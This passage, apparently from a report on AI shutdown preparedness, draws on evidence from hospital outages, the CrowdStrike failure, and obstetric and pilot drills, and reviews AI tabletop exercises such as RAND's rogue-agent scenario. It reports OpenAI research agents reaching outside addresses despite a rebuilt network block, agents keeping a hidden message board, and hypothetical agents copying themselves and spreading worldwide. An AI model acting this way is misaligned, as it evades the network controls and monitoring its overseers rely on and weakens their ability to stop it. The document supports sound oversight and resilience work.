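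The replacement, Opus 4.8, also had problems. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4594* (2026), a copy of a status notice, records eight minutes of errors a little over an hour after the suspension notice. On the following Tuesday, about 10% of requests to Opus 4.8 failed for nearly two hours, according to Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4692* (2026). Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) describes the first of three more incidents that Wednesday. An influx of displaced Fable users is a plausible cause, but Opus 4.8 had also produced errors on 6 and 8 June, before Fable's release.

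Security specialists complained most. Mythos 5 had been available only to selected organisations that used it to find weaknesses in important software, and Red Hot Cyber reports that the suspension left defenders of critical infrastructure without it. An open letter, quoted in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), said that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". It had nearly 150 signatories by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories knew the work well, but a letter written within days of the withdrawal could not show whether losing the model had allowed any attack to succeed.

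The June 2026 suspension was a mild test because the models were new and a close substitute from the same company remained available. Forrester warned that the next suspension might come longer after a release, when customers have had more time to become dependent.

### What happens when hospitals lose their records

Hospitals have far more experience of losing a system they depend on. In *Contingency Planning for Electronic Health Record-Based Care Continuity* (2014), Dean Sittig, Daniel Gonzalez and Hardeep Singh surveyed American healthcare institutions and received 50 replies. Of those that replied, 96% had lost access to their electronic records without warning at least once in three years, and 70% had an outage longer than eight hours. Three reported that an outage had injured patients.

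Hospitals normally have downtime procedures, such as paper forms for ordering tests. For *Implications of Electronic Health Record Downtime* (2018), Ethan Larsen and colleagues searched 80,381 reports of patient safety incidents and found 76 that explicitly involved an outage. In 35 of these (46%), the procedures were missing or staff had not followed them. Staff had carried them out successfully in only 21. Almost half of the incidents concerned laboratory orders and results, and common problems included mixing up patients and failing to pass on information.

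The 46% comes from incident reports, and outages that went smoothly produced none, so it doesn't measure how often fallback plans fail. The 21 cases may be more worrying, because something went wrong even though staff followed the plan. A paper form works only if somebody carries it to the laboratory and brings the result back to the right patient, and a tabletop exercise can easily skip those steps.

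Serious harm from outages of electronic health records seems to be uncommon, at least in surgery. Andrew Harrison and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical Impact of Intraoperative Electronic Health Record Downtime on Surgical Patients*, compared about 4,100 patients who had surgery during an outage to a similar number who did not. The outage group had somewhat longer operations and hospital stays, but the researchers found no difference in deaths within 30 days. Operating theatres may cope better than busy wards because a team of trained staff is watching one patient.

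### The CrowdStrike outage, July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had been affected. Many could not start normally, and a technician had to delete the faulty file on each one. CrowdStrike's chief executive said on 25 July that 97% were running again.

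During the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, a spare computer was no help if it ran the same software. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), Jeffrey Tully and colleagues used internet scans to check 2,232 American hospitals and found that 759, about a third, had lost at least one online service. Of the 1,098 services that disappeared, they classed 239 as directly involved in patient care. Most came back within six hours. CrowdStrike rejected the study because the researchers had not confirmed that the affected networks ran its software. Because of this weakness, the numbers are best read as a rough estimate.

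Delta Air Lines had trouble long after its computers were running again. It cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put the cost at $500 million. The software that matches crews to flights could not keep up with the accumulated changes, so Delta had aircraft and staff but did not know where the staff were.

Any restart can leave a system with a backlog to clear. If work piles up for D days while the system is off, and the system then processes work at r times the rate at which new work arrives, clearing the backlog takes D / (r − 1) days. A system that processes work 25% faster than it arrives needs 12 days to catch up after a three-day stop.

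In *CrowdStrike Outage: Lessons for Operational Resilience* (2024), the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, reported that firms that had already identified their most important services and the suppliers behind them were better able to decide what to restore first. The regulator requires firms to identify both, so it was partly judging its own rule.

### What a deployer can rehearse

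A deployer first has to know where it uses the model. Forrester recommends listing every workflow whose code names a specific model and asking suppliers which models their products use. Staff can check the list by replacing the model's name with an invented one in a test copy of the software. A well-built program will switch to the fallback and raise an alarm, but a badly built one may keep sending the same request for hours or skip the step that needed the model without alerting anyone.

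Staff then need to test the fallback model on real work, because instructions tuned for one model may work poorly with another. They can run 200 finished tasks through both models and compare the results. They also need to know whether the fallback has enough spare capacity. A service already using 60% of its capacity can take on only two-thirds more work, and in an emergency other organizations may move their customers to it at the same time.

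A fallback from the same developer is cheaper to maintain and usually behaves more like the original, but the two may fail together. During the first 37 minutes of the 16 June incident, all of Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models were affected. A model from another developer avoids this problem but requires a second contract and a second set of instructions to keep up to date. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) describes a fault on 16 July that lasted four and a half hours, during which up to 31% of Copilot's requests to Fable failed. Users could avoid the errors by selecting another model or letting Copilot choose one.

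Some work will have to go back to people. An agent that makes one payment a minute makes 1,440 a day. A clerk who takes five minutes per payment can make 96 in an eight-hour shift, so replacing the agent takes 15 clerks. If only a tenth of the payments are urgent, two clerks are enough. A rehearsal can test whether anyone can identify the urgent payments without the agent, and whether the clerks' bank logins still work.

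#### Stopping agents safely

An agent can stop safely between steps if a record outside the agent shows which steps it has finished. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a version of this for databases in *Sagas* (1987). They split a long task into short transactions and paired each with a compensating transaction. If the task stops partway, the system can either continue from the last finished step or run the compensating transactions in reverse order. A hotel booking is easy to cancel, but an email can't be unsent, so the designer should put steps like sending an email as late as possible.

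Giving every payment its own number solves the problem of the 33 duplicates, provided that the bank refuses to process the same number twice. Testers can check this by killing the agent mid-task, restarting it and comparing its records with those of a test bank. They should time some stops for just after a payment goes out, as well as stopping the agent at random. If a stop can cause a duplicate during only one second in every sixty, a hundred random stops have a 19% chance of all missing that second.

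Letting agents finish their current step makes a shutdown more orderly, but it is the wrong choice when that step is harmful. Deployers therefore also need to rehearse stopping agents mid-step and then finding out what each one had already done.

#### Calling the developer

A deployer may have to reach the developer at night, either to report harm or to ask why the model has become unavailable. Placing a real call at night will show whether the number works and whether the person who answers can help. Forrester points out that the law may bar a supplier from giving any notice. Part of the rehearsal should therefore begin with the model going offline without warning, to see how long staff take to notice and how they find out why.

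#### A trial day without the system

The most convincing rehearsal takes the system away from its users. A company might begin with one team for an hour and work up to a whole department for a day, while someone stands ready to restore access. Staff should write down every task they couldn't do and every workaround they invented. In a hospital, the organisers should follow a few test orders to the laboratory and back, since almost half of the incidents Larsen and colleagues found involved laboratory orders or results.

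A trial day disrupts normal work, and people who know about it in advance will do the difficult work the day before. It also can't reproduce the third day of an outage, when the backlog has grown and the people doing the manual work are tired. A company that can't spare a full day could test on paper just the job it would least like to lose, such as the month-end payroll run.

### Restart as a separate decision

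Pressure to restart begins as soon as a system is shut down, because customers are waiting, the immediate harm has stopped, and somebody usually has a plausible repair. OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet in July 2026 after such a repair. OpenAI records that three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July, hours after it came up, but an attempt early on 8 July succeeded.

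Those three failures were weak evidence. Even if 63% of attempts succeeded, three in a row would fail about one time in twenty. It takes about 300 failures in a row to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attempts succeed. That calculation assumes that each attempt is like the last, but capable agents look for a new route when one is blocked.

OpenAI restarted much more cautiously after the alert of 19 July. It rebuilt the compromised systems, initially blocked all outgoing network connections, and required its research agents to run inside small isolated virtual machines. It then chose to re-enable models one workload (a particular training run, evaluation or other job) at a time. Each workload must meet conditions on its environment, network access, prompts, monitoring and review. OpenAI did not automatically clear even lower-risk cybersecurity evaluations.

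Restarting one workload at a time limits how much damage a mistaken restart can do, and it gives operators a chance to notice trouble in one job before they start the next. It is also slow, which OpenAI could accept because these were internal research systems with no customers waiting. A developer of a public product could similarly restart by customer group or by feature, for example by restoring agents' ability to read files before their ability to send payments.

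Anthropic also brought its models back gradually in June and July. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a set of US organisations got Mythos back after the government approved their access on 26 June. Fable returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July and was to return to the cloud platforms as quickly as possible. GitHub (2026) announced, also on 1 July, that Copilot had Fable again. For the first week, subscribers could use only half of their usual weekly allowance on Fable. That cap may have had more to do with capacity or price than with danger, but a developer could use a similar cap to limit harm.

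Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards. This evidence for the restart addressed the complaint that had led to the order, but it could not rule out other jailbreaks.

The restored model also behaved differently. The new classifier blocked more harmless coding requests and passed them to Opus 4.8. *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It* (Harvey, 2026) reports mixed reactions from developers. In the two weeks after access returned, 26.9% of pull requests by developers in Hua's study named Fable, down from 82.3% before the withdrawal. The usage cap, the blocked requests and satisfaction with Opus could all have contributed. A deployer therefore has to make its own decision about restarting. It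 should repeat its tests on the restored model and deal with half-finished tasks before it reconnects its agents.

Both decisions need a named person to approve them, preferably someone who isn't losing money while the system is off. The engineer who made the repair should present the evidence but not judge it.

It is hard to decide which customers to reconnect first, because those who need the service most are often those who would be hurt most if the problem recurred. A hospital may want the model back first, but if its fallback is working, it is safer to start with users whose mistakes are easy to reverse. If patients are already being harmed without the model, the hospital may have to be reconnected first, with extra people checking the output.

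Organisers can rehearse this decision by giving the restart team a repair that fixes only part of a planted fault. The team passes if it finds the remaining fault before reconnecting anyone, or if it notices the fault after reconnecting the first small group and shuts the system down again. Organisers can make the exercise harder by having someone play an important customer who phones every twenty minutes to ask when the service will be back.

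## Whether drills improve performance in real emergencies

After a drill, organisers usually ask participants whether it was useful, and they usually say it was. Their answers show that they like drills, but not that they will do better in the next one. Even people who do better in drills may do no better in a real emergency. A developer that pays for shutdown drills wants better performance in real emergencies, which is harder to measure than participants' opinions or their performance in drills.

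People who evaluate training often use Kirkpatrick's four-level scale. *Study protocol training for life*, the plan for a trial of obstetric training, lists the levels as the trainees' reaction, their learning, changes in their behaviour, and outcomes such as patients' health. Researchers can measure reaction with a questionnaire and learning with a written test or a second drill. Changes in behaviour and outcomes appear only in real work, so researchers have to wait until enough real emergencies have occurred to measure them.

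Much of the best evidence comes from childbirth, because births are common, some become emergencies with little warning, and hospitals record the babies' condition. Even so, studies don't always measure how staff perform in real work. *Simulation-Based Training in Emergency Obstetric Care in Sub-Saharan and Central Africa*, a review of 47 studies, found 29 that reported on knowledge and skills but only 12 that measured behaviour. In another review, *The effectiveness of training in emergency obstetric care*, almost 60% of the studies examined clinical practice.

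There is much less evidence on disaster exercises. Hsu, Jenckes and colleagues (2004), in *Effectiveness of Hospital Staff Mass-Casualty Incident Training Methods*, found 21 studies that met their criteria and concluded that the evidence was limited. Tabletop exercises about rare events are the hardest to evaluate. A hospital can hold one every year for decades without ever having the disaster it rehearses, so the organisers can collect little except opinions.

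### Surprise in the flight simulator

Airline pilots practise emergencies regularly, but they usually know what is coming. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies from the pilots' regular training: a stall (in which the wings lose lift), a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced the emergencies both as presented in training and in a less predictable form. The pilots responded appropriately and similarly to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied widely.

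These pilots had practised all three emergencies many times, and had apparently partly learned how to pass a test whose contents they knew.

The study was small and did not report any check on whether the pilots were actually surprised, as *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) points out. The 2017 experiment included such a check. The researchers taught 20 airline pilots a standard procedure for recovering from a stall, then put each of them through the same stall twice, once with warning and once without, in varying order. Before the stall without warning, they told the pilots that the next part of the session concerned illusions of movement. Just as the stall began, they asked the pilots to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles.

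Landman and colleagues scored how well pilots followed four parts of the recovery procedure, such as pushing the nose down before doing anything else. Fourteen of the 20 pilots met fewer of the criteria when the stall surprised them, and the other six met the same number. All 20 still recovered safely. Several had missed criteria even when they expected the stall, and the researchers accept that fully proficient pilots might have been less affected by the surprise.

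The following year, the same group reported an experiment on whether a different kind of practice helps. Twenty airline pilots each flew 14 short practice runs, about half an hour in all, in a simulator set up as a small twin-propeller aircraft that most of them hadn't flown much. All practised engine and rudder failures. Ten pilots knew which failure was coming and repeated it several times before moving on to the next. For the other ten, the researchers mixed up the failures and varied the wind and the timing. Before the first run of each pair, they told these pilots only that something would go wrong.

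The pilots in the unpredictable group took longer to identify some of the failures during practice. Then all 20 flew a test at an unfamiliar airport, where one engine slowly lost power and the rudder later stopped working properly. Nine of the ten in the unpredictable group landed on the runway. Of the other ten, two did so and four lost control in the air.

Both groups enjoyed the practice almost equally, rating it 44.7 and 43.9 out of 49 on average. A company that judged the two courses by questionnaire would have had no reason to prefer either. Judging them by performance during practice would have been even more misleading, because the predictable group did better at that stage.

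The researchers also tested the pilots on a surprise unrelated to the practice, an airspeed indicator that gave false readings, and found no clear difference between the two groups. Ten pilots per group are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but the result suggests that varied practice taught the pilots how an aircraft behaves with uneven thrust without making them better at handling surprises in general. The experiment had other limits. The test came soon after the practice, so it doesn't show how long the advantage lasts, and the researchers had moved three pilots between groups to balance their experience. Like the other two experiments, it took place entirely in a simulator.

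### Drills and real births

The best-known success of drills in real emergencies comes from Southmead Hospital in Bristol. In 2000 it began holding one-day courses in which midwives and doctors practised emergencies together. According to *Prevention of brachial plexus injury*, each course included half an hour on shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders get stuck after the head is out. The course became a training package called PROMPT (Practical Obstetric Multi-Professional Training).

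In *Does Training in Obstetric Emergencies Improve Neonatal Outcome?*, Draycott and colleagues (2006) compared births at the hospital before and after the courses began, mainly using the Apgar score, which rates a newborn's condition out of ten. The share of babies with a low score five minutes after birth fell from 0.86% (73 of 8,430) before the training to 0.44% (49 of 11,030) afterwards, according to *Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)*, a review of the training package by Papageorgiou, Brodowski and colleagues (2025). Brain injury from lack of oxygen also fell by about half.

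Staff remained better at handling births in which the baby's shoulders got stuck. Before the training, roughly 10% of these babies had injured arm nerves. In 2009–2012, 8 out of 562 did (1.4%).

THISTLE, a randomised trial in Scotland, did not reproduce the improvement in Apgar scores. Draycott was a co-author, so the researchers were hardly sceptical of the training. *The thistle study*, an early description of the design, sets out a plan to introduce PROMPT in 12 maternity units, in three groups of four, six months apart and in random order. Every unit would eventually get the training, and until then the researchers could compare the units that had started with those still waiting.

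Lenguerrand, Winter and colleagues reported the results in *Effect of hands-on interprofessional simulation training for local emergencies in Scotland* (2019). Over 87,204 births, the share of babies with a low score rose from 1.32% before the training to 1.59% after it. After adjusting for the general trend, the researchers found that the odds of a low score were 21% lower in units scheduled to have started training. The 95% confidence interval ran from 37% lower to 1% higher, so this could have been chance. Some units had started early, others late, and two not at all. When the researchers used the actual starting dates, the odds were 1% higher after training, with an interval from 16% lower to 22% higher.

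#### Why the two studies disagree

A before-and-after study cannot separate the effect of training from the effects of other changes at the same time. A hospital that starts a new course may also hire staff, buy monitors or see fewer high-risk patients. In Scotland, a simple before-and-after comparison would have made it appear that PROMPT raised the share of babies in poor condition by a fifth. Papageorgiou and colleagues come close to that mistake when they list the trial under "worsened outcomes", although the trial found no effect. The fall in Bristol was large enough that it was unlikely to be due to chance, but nobody knows how the rate would have changed without the course.

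The Scottish trial has a different weakness. It measured the effect of introducing a training programme to hospitals, whether or not they carried it out. Some units left out core sessions, including those on monitoring the baby and, in several cases, on stuck shoulders. The researchers couldn't count how many staff attended, but thought it unlikely that any unit had trained the 90–95% that successful hospitals had reached. Using the real starting dates corrects for the delays but loses some of the protection against bias that random ordering gives. For example, the units that started late may have been the ones already short of staff.

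The trial shows that the benefit shrinks when a health service tries to spread the Bristol course, though the course might still work in another hospital that copied it fully. The odds of a low score fell by 49% in Bristol, more than even the favourable end of either Scottish interval. A company that hears of another company's excellent drills should expect a result closer to Scotland's unless it puts in the same effort.

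Published studies also overstate the benefits of training. Papageorgiou and colleagues found improvements in 37 of the 42 studies they reviewed, but hospitals whose results got worse have less reason to publish. Papageorgiou and colleagues also run PROMPT courses, and they report that their own hospital in Hannover "substantially reduced" bad outcomes. Nerve injuries there fell from 7 in 48 births in which the baby's shoulders got stuck to 1 in 23. If the training had no effect, a difference that large would still occur by chance about one time in four.

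Only a minority of studies of emergency training are randomised trials. *Effects of emergency obstetric care training on maternal and perinatal outcomes*, which reports a South African trial, describes earlier reviews that covered 101 studies, only 13 of them randomised. A review by Merriel and colleagues, which Papageorgiou and colleagues summarise, covered 11 randomised trials of hands-on training for several kinds of hospital emergency. It found low-certainty evidence that such training may make little or no difference to survival.

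#### What seems to make the difference

Two other randomised trials are more encouraging. In the Dutch TOSTI trial, team training halved injuries to babies from stuck shoulders, although the confidence interval ran from a 75% reduction to almost no reduction. This matches the long-term result in Bristol. Freeing a stuck shoulder takes a short series of physical movements that are much the same each time, and the team knows within minutes whether they worked. A low Apgar score can have many causes, so half an hour of practice on one of them may barely change the number of low scores.

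*Outcomes of a Program to Reduce Birth-Related Mortality in Tanzania* (Kamala, Ersdal and Moshiro, 2025) reports on a programme at 30 hospitals and clinics. Deaths around birth fell from 15.3 to 12.5 per 1,000, an 18% reduction after adjustment. The whole improvement was in deaths within a day of birth, which fell by 39% after adjustment, while stillbirths during labour didn't change. Staff practised regularly in their own workplace, but they also received new equipment, local facilitators and data on their results. The trial is therefore good evidence for the package as a whole, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from the drills.

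Skills are of little use without the staff and resources to apply them. The South African report cites a study by Varghese and colleagues in which training improved knowledge and skills, but staff became no better at recognising or treating women with complications. Trained people had left, and drugs arrived irregularly. Similarly, shutdown drills at an AI developer could fail to help in a real emergency if many of the engineers who rehearsed have since left or the backup login has expired.

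Who takes part also seems to matter. *Mono-Professional Simulation-Based Obstetric Training in a Low-Resource Setting* describes a 2025 trial in which training only the junior doctors who lead the response to obstetric emergencies did not improve patient outcomes. Most of the successful programmes had trained several professions together, and an earlier study of PROMPT-style courses found that the units with improvements had trained nearly all their staff. These comparisons are across different programmes and hospitals, so they don't prove that training the whole team caused the success.

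The common belief that drills must take place in the real workplace has less support. *GENESISS 2*, a review of workplace simulation, describes a trial in 12 maternity units in which four hours of on-site practice improved newborn resuscitation. But four other comparisons found no significant difference, including one between drills at the hospital and drills at a training centre. On-site drills can also expose faults in the site itself.

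Training may also change how readily people act. In the Dutch trial, trained teams gave more large blood transfusions and more often used drastic treatments for bleeding, such as removing the womb. The researchers thought the training had encouraged earlier treatment, as intended, and left severe bleeding out of the outcome they used to judge whether the training was worth its cost. They may be right, but if some of those treatments were unnecessary, leaving them out makes the training look better than it was. A team that has repeatedly rehearsed AI shutdowns might likewise stop systems sooner and more often, so managers would need to track unnecessary shutdowns as well as fast ones.

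### Crews with the same training

People with similar training can respond to the same emergency at very different speeds. The *International HRA Empirical Study* (Lois, Dang and colleagues, 2009) tested methods for predicting human error in nuclear plants. It put 14 crews of licensed operators through the same faults in a simulator in Halden, Norway. In one scenario, a tube burst inside a steam generator, and each crew had to identify and isolate the leaking generator. The fastest crew took about 10 minutes and the slowest about 21.

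In a harder version, a broken steam pipe and missing radiation readings hid the usual signs of the leak. Crews then took from about 20 to 45 minutes, and half needed more than 25. All were professionals with written procedures for this fault. The simulator's screens differed from the panels in their own plants, which may have added to the spread in times.

A developer that times one shutdown drill has measured only one team on one day. If the spring drill takes 18 minutes and the autumn drill takes 13 with different people on duty, the improvement could easily come from the change of team. To see whether practice is helping, the developer would have to compare the same people over several drills of similar difficulty, or run enough drills for the differences between teams to average out. Those differences also matter for planning, because a developer that sets its safety limits around the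 typical team's time will be too slow in about half of its emergencies.

Testing team members individually may not reveal which teams are slow. In one obstetric study that Papageorgiou and colleagues describe, 19 teams of six treated an actor or dummy with eclampsia, a dangerous kind of seizure in pregnancy. How quickly a team gave the right drug was not clearly related to its members' scores on tests of knowledge and manual skill. The faster teams declared the emergency aloud earlier, and their members more often confirmed instructions to one another. With only 19 teams, the study could have missed a weak relation between knowledge and speed, and good teams may communicate this way without it being the reason they are fast. Even so, a written quiz about the shutdown procedure is a poor substitute for watching the team carry it out.

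### How fast skills fade

Skills fade when people don't use them between drills. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur et al., 1998) combined 189 results from 53 earlier publications. After more than a year without practice, the average person performed worse than about 92% of people had immediately after training. Mental tasks and tasks that demand accuracy faded faster than physical tasks and tasks that demand speed. AI shutdowns consist largely of interpreting alerts, choosing what to stop and typing the right commands, so the skills they require are probably among those that fade faster.

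The average hides a good deal of variation. *Efficacy of educational interventions on improving medical emergency readiness of rural healthcare*, a review, gives these knowledge scores for a one-day Australian course on emergencies in mothers and newborns:

| Subject | Before | After | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teamwork and communication | 50% | 60% | 55% | 68% |
| Managing risk | 25% | 58% | 59% | 58% |
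| Treating eclampsia | 25% | 59% | 41% | 61% |

Within six months, staff had lost about half of their gains on eclampsia but kept what they had learned about managing risk. The recovery at 12 months is hard to interpret. The review lists 294 participants before the course, 120 just after it and 90 at follow-up, and those who still answered may have been the most motivated. Some may also have read up on the subject or treated a real patient.

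Skills learned in PROMPT courses follow a similar pattern. Papageorgiou and colleagues report that many participants kept their practical skills for six to twelve months, while others needed to rehearse more often, and that knowledge fell measurably within six months. In a cost model built on the Dutch trial, the benefits of training began to shrink after about three months; one on-site refresher prevented about 8 bad outcomes per 1,000 births, and three refreshers spread over nine months prevented about 11.

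The extra sessions still helped, but each one added less than the one before. The first course cost €25,546 and each refresher €9,035, so short, frequent refreshers were also much cheaper than repeating the whole course. These benefits are modelled estimates that partly reflect assumptions about how quickly skills fade.

A yearly drill is probably too infrequent for a shutdown team that never uses the procedure in its daily work. Nobody has measured the right interval for AI shutdowns. Three months is a reasonable starting point for the steps that need memory and judgement, and a team can adjust it by checking what people can still do without a reminder at the start of each drill.

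### What carries over to an AI shutdown

Real AI shutdowns are too rare for a trial like the Scottish one. If drills raised the share of emergencies stopped in time from half to three-quarters, a very large benefit, a researcher would still need 55 to 60 emergencies each from teams with and without drills to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A company with two emergencies a year would need more than fifty years to collect enough for both groups. Developers could pool their records, but they run different systems and hold different drills, which would make the comparison harder.

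Any claim that drills improve AI shutdowns will rest for a long time on evidence from other fields and on performance in the drills themselves. The evidence from other fields applies best to steps that, like freeing a baby's stuck shoulder during birth, follow a fairly fixed procedure and let staff see whether they worked. These steps include revoking an agent's credentials, calling the cloud provider and searching for leftover copies. Practice probably makes people faster and more reliable at them.

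It is less certain that drills improve the decision to stop. The people who responded to OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026 correctly traced the suspicious activity and still saw no reason to end the run. Rehearsing an obvious emergency would have given them little practice in this judgement. The pilot experiments suggest that organisers should vary the faults, mix them with harmless events and let the team work out what is wrong. They also suggest that the team may then perform worse in the drills, at least at first, and enjoy them no more than easy ones. A manager who rewards fast times in drills will be tempted to make them predictable again.

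#### Failures that nobody rehearsed

Even varied drills cover only the failures that somebody thought of. Pruchnicki, Key and Rao (2019) reviewed about 400 works for the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration in *Problem Solving/Decision Making and Procedures for Unexpected Events*. They argued that accidents are too rare and varied to train for each one, so crews also need to be able to adapt to the unexpected. But they found that researchers had no settled way to measure that ability. They recommended first identifying and measuring the specific skills that help crews respond well, because only then can anyone test whether a course improves them.

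Some airline crews have coped well with emergencies they had never practised. In 2009, the pilots of US Airways Flight 1549 lost both engines to a flock of geese and landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived. But crews who crashed after an unexpected event had also trained regularly, so a few famous successes can't show how much training helped.

AI systems are likely to produce more new kinds of failure than aircraft do. The staff who found the agents' message board at OpenAI had no obvious precedent for it. In the pilot experiment, the pilots who had practised unpredictably did not clearly outperform the others on an unrelated surprise, in which an instrument gave false readings. Likewise, a team that has drilled for many varieties of runaway payment may be no better prepared for an agent that copies itself than a team that has drilled for only one. It can still reuse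 the parts of the response that don't depend on the cause, such as knowing who may order a stop and how to reach the cloud company. This is a reason to spend much of each drill on those shared parts.

#### Who happens to be on duty

A drill can only help if the people who took part are there when the emergency comes. If 12 engineers take turns on call and four of them attended the last drill, there is a one in three chance that the engineer who answers the alert has practised. If the response also needs a security specialist and an executive, and a third of each group attended, the chance that all three people have practised is about 4%. With 90% attendance in each group, it is about 73%.

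Staff turnover also matters, by the same calculation. With no turnover, the share of people on the rota who have practised stays at 90%. If a third of them are replaced over the year by people who haven't practised, that share drops to 60%, and the chance that all three people have practised falls to 22%. The obstetric programmes that trained nearly everyone had to release staff from the wards, which accounted for about 89% of the annual cost in Bristol. An AI developer would similarly spend most of its drill budget on people's time, and would be tempted to send the same few enthusiasts to every drill.

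#### A system that changes between drills

Some of what a team learns in a shutdown drill can be out of date within months, because the AI service may by then have a new model, new permissions for its agents and a new cloud partner. By contrast, a midwife's practice at freeing a baby's stuck shoulders stays relevant even if her memory of it fades, because shoulders get stuck in the same way every year. People who remember an outdated shutdown drill well may be worse off than people who have forgotten it. For example, an engineer who confidently runs last year's command might stop the copies of the model in two regions and overlook a third region that opened after the drill.

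Habits such as declaring an emergency early and repeating instructions back should still work after a major change, but commands, contact lists and the inventory of model copies may be out of date. A company can rehearse the affected step whenever it makes such a change, even if the next full drill is months away. If it moves to a new cloud provider in March, for example, it can telephone the provider that night to check whether anyone there can stop the model.

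That call would be useful even if nobody learned anything from it, because it can reveal a wrong number. Staff can correct the number the next morning and call again to check. If the second call gets through, the company knows the correction worked without needing a randomised trial.

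## AI tabletop exercises held so far

The AI exercises that organisers have described publicly are all tabletops or strategy games. Most rehearse how a government would deliberate, and none required anyone to stop a running system. They are still useful because players repeatedly found that they lacked things they would need for a shutdown.

### CISA's two exercises of 2024

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber defence agency, held its first exercise on AI incidents on 13 June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* reports that more than 50 AI experts from government and industry spent four hours on a simulated cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system. Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia took part, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds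 for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA withheld the details of the scenario at the time, as organisers usually do, but has since posted the scenario online.

Participants had to work out what they would tell one another, how companies and the government would contact each other, and how their own procedures would work in a multi-stage incident. The exercise covered only incidents serious enough to disrupt a system's behaviour and require someone to intervene, so a shutdown could well have come up. But the objectives on CISA's page about its *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* are about sharing information, improving response plans and staying resilient, and don't include testing whether participants can stop their own systems.

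The second exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025. It mainly covers what companies can voluntarily tell the agency about an AI security incident and what the agency then does with the information.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body set up by large AI developers, warns against conflating information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, because each serves a different purpose. In the Friday evening example, a good information-sharing playbook would have helped the developer warn banks about the misdirected payments, but it would not have given the on-call engineer the authority to halt the agent.

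### RAND's Robot Insurgency

In the best-documented exercise, a government wants to shut machines down and finds that it can't. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs that RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025, each with different players. RAND limited each run to two hours and required no preparation so that it could repeat the exercise with many kinds of people.

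The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. A facilitator, playing the National Security Advisor, asked them to diagnose the situation, discuss courses of action and recommend one. Of the 50 players in the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The players in the fourth group were all officials. The third group's 12 players included one official and nine junior analysts.

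#### The first turn: an unknown attacker

In the scenario, a cyberattack has hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power plants. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players had to decide whom to suspect, how to respond, and how to prevent another attack.

Players in every run wanted to shut down the machines that might be infected and to cut critical infrastructure off from the attack. They preferred to stop only the riskiest machines, but they didn't know which those were or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. They would first have needed a record of the machines in use across the country. To list the infrastructure to disconnect, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's critical sectors, but these are whole industries, such as energy, and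 are too broad for deciding which individual sites, such as pumping stations, to disconnect first.

The government also couldn't shut the machines down by itself, and the players recognised that they would need the companies that build, sell and run them, some of which are abroad. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines, since a compromised machine might not obey a command. In two runs, players raised concerns about security and civil rights when they looked back at what could have been done beforehand. For security, the risk is that an attacker who gained control of such switches could turn off many machines at once.

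The players also did not know how much damage a shutdown would do. They expected their emergency measures to cause serious economic and social harm and asked for estimates, but nobody had any. In the terms of the stopping rule, they lacked both p, the probability that the danger is real, and C, the harm from a needless stop. Because they did not know whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards aggressive and disruptive measures. Under the rule, a larger possible loss justifies such measures, but without even a rough figure for C the players could not tell how far to go.

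#### The second turn: the attacker revealed

The players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected, and the responses were incompatible:

| Suspected attacker | What the players thought it would require |
|---|---|
| China | Treating the attack as an act of war and moving to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | A broad international coalition, preferably including China |
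| A rogue AI agent | Rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks and stop the agent spreading |

The second turn is set a week later. The players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking control of factories. The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

Players in all four runs now called international cooperation vital, including cooperation with China. They wanted a private channel to Beijing, set up before any crisis. A group that had spent the week mobilising against China would have had to ask the Chinese government for help. The players also wanted to attack the agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had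 probably compromised the telephone and data networks needed to coordinate the response.

The late disclosure made some first-turn choices look much better than others. The players had identified several measures that made sense whoever was responsible, which they called "no-regret" options: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. The label doesn't fit isolating a data centre, which would cut off every customer in it, and the players had just admitted that they couldn't estimate such effects. But isolation does work the same way against a foreign army and a runaway agent.

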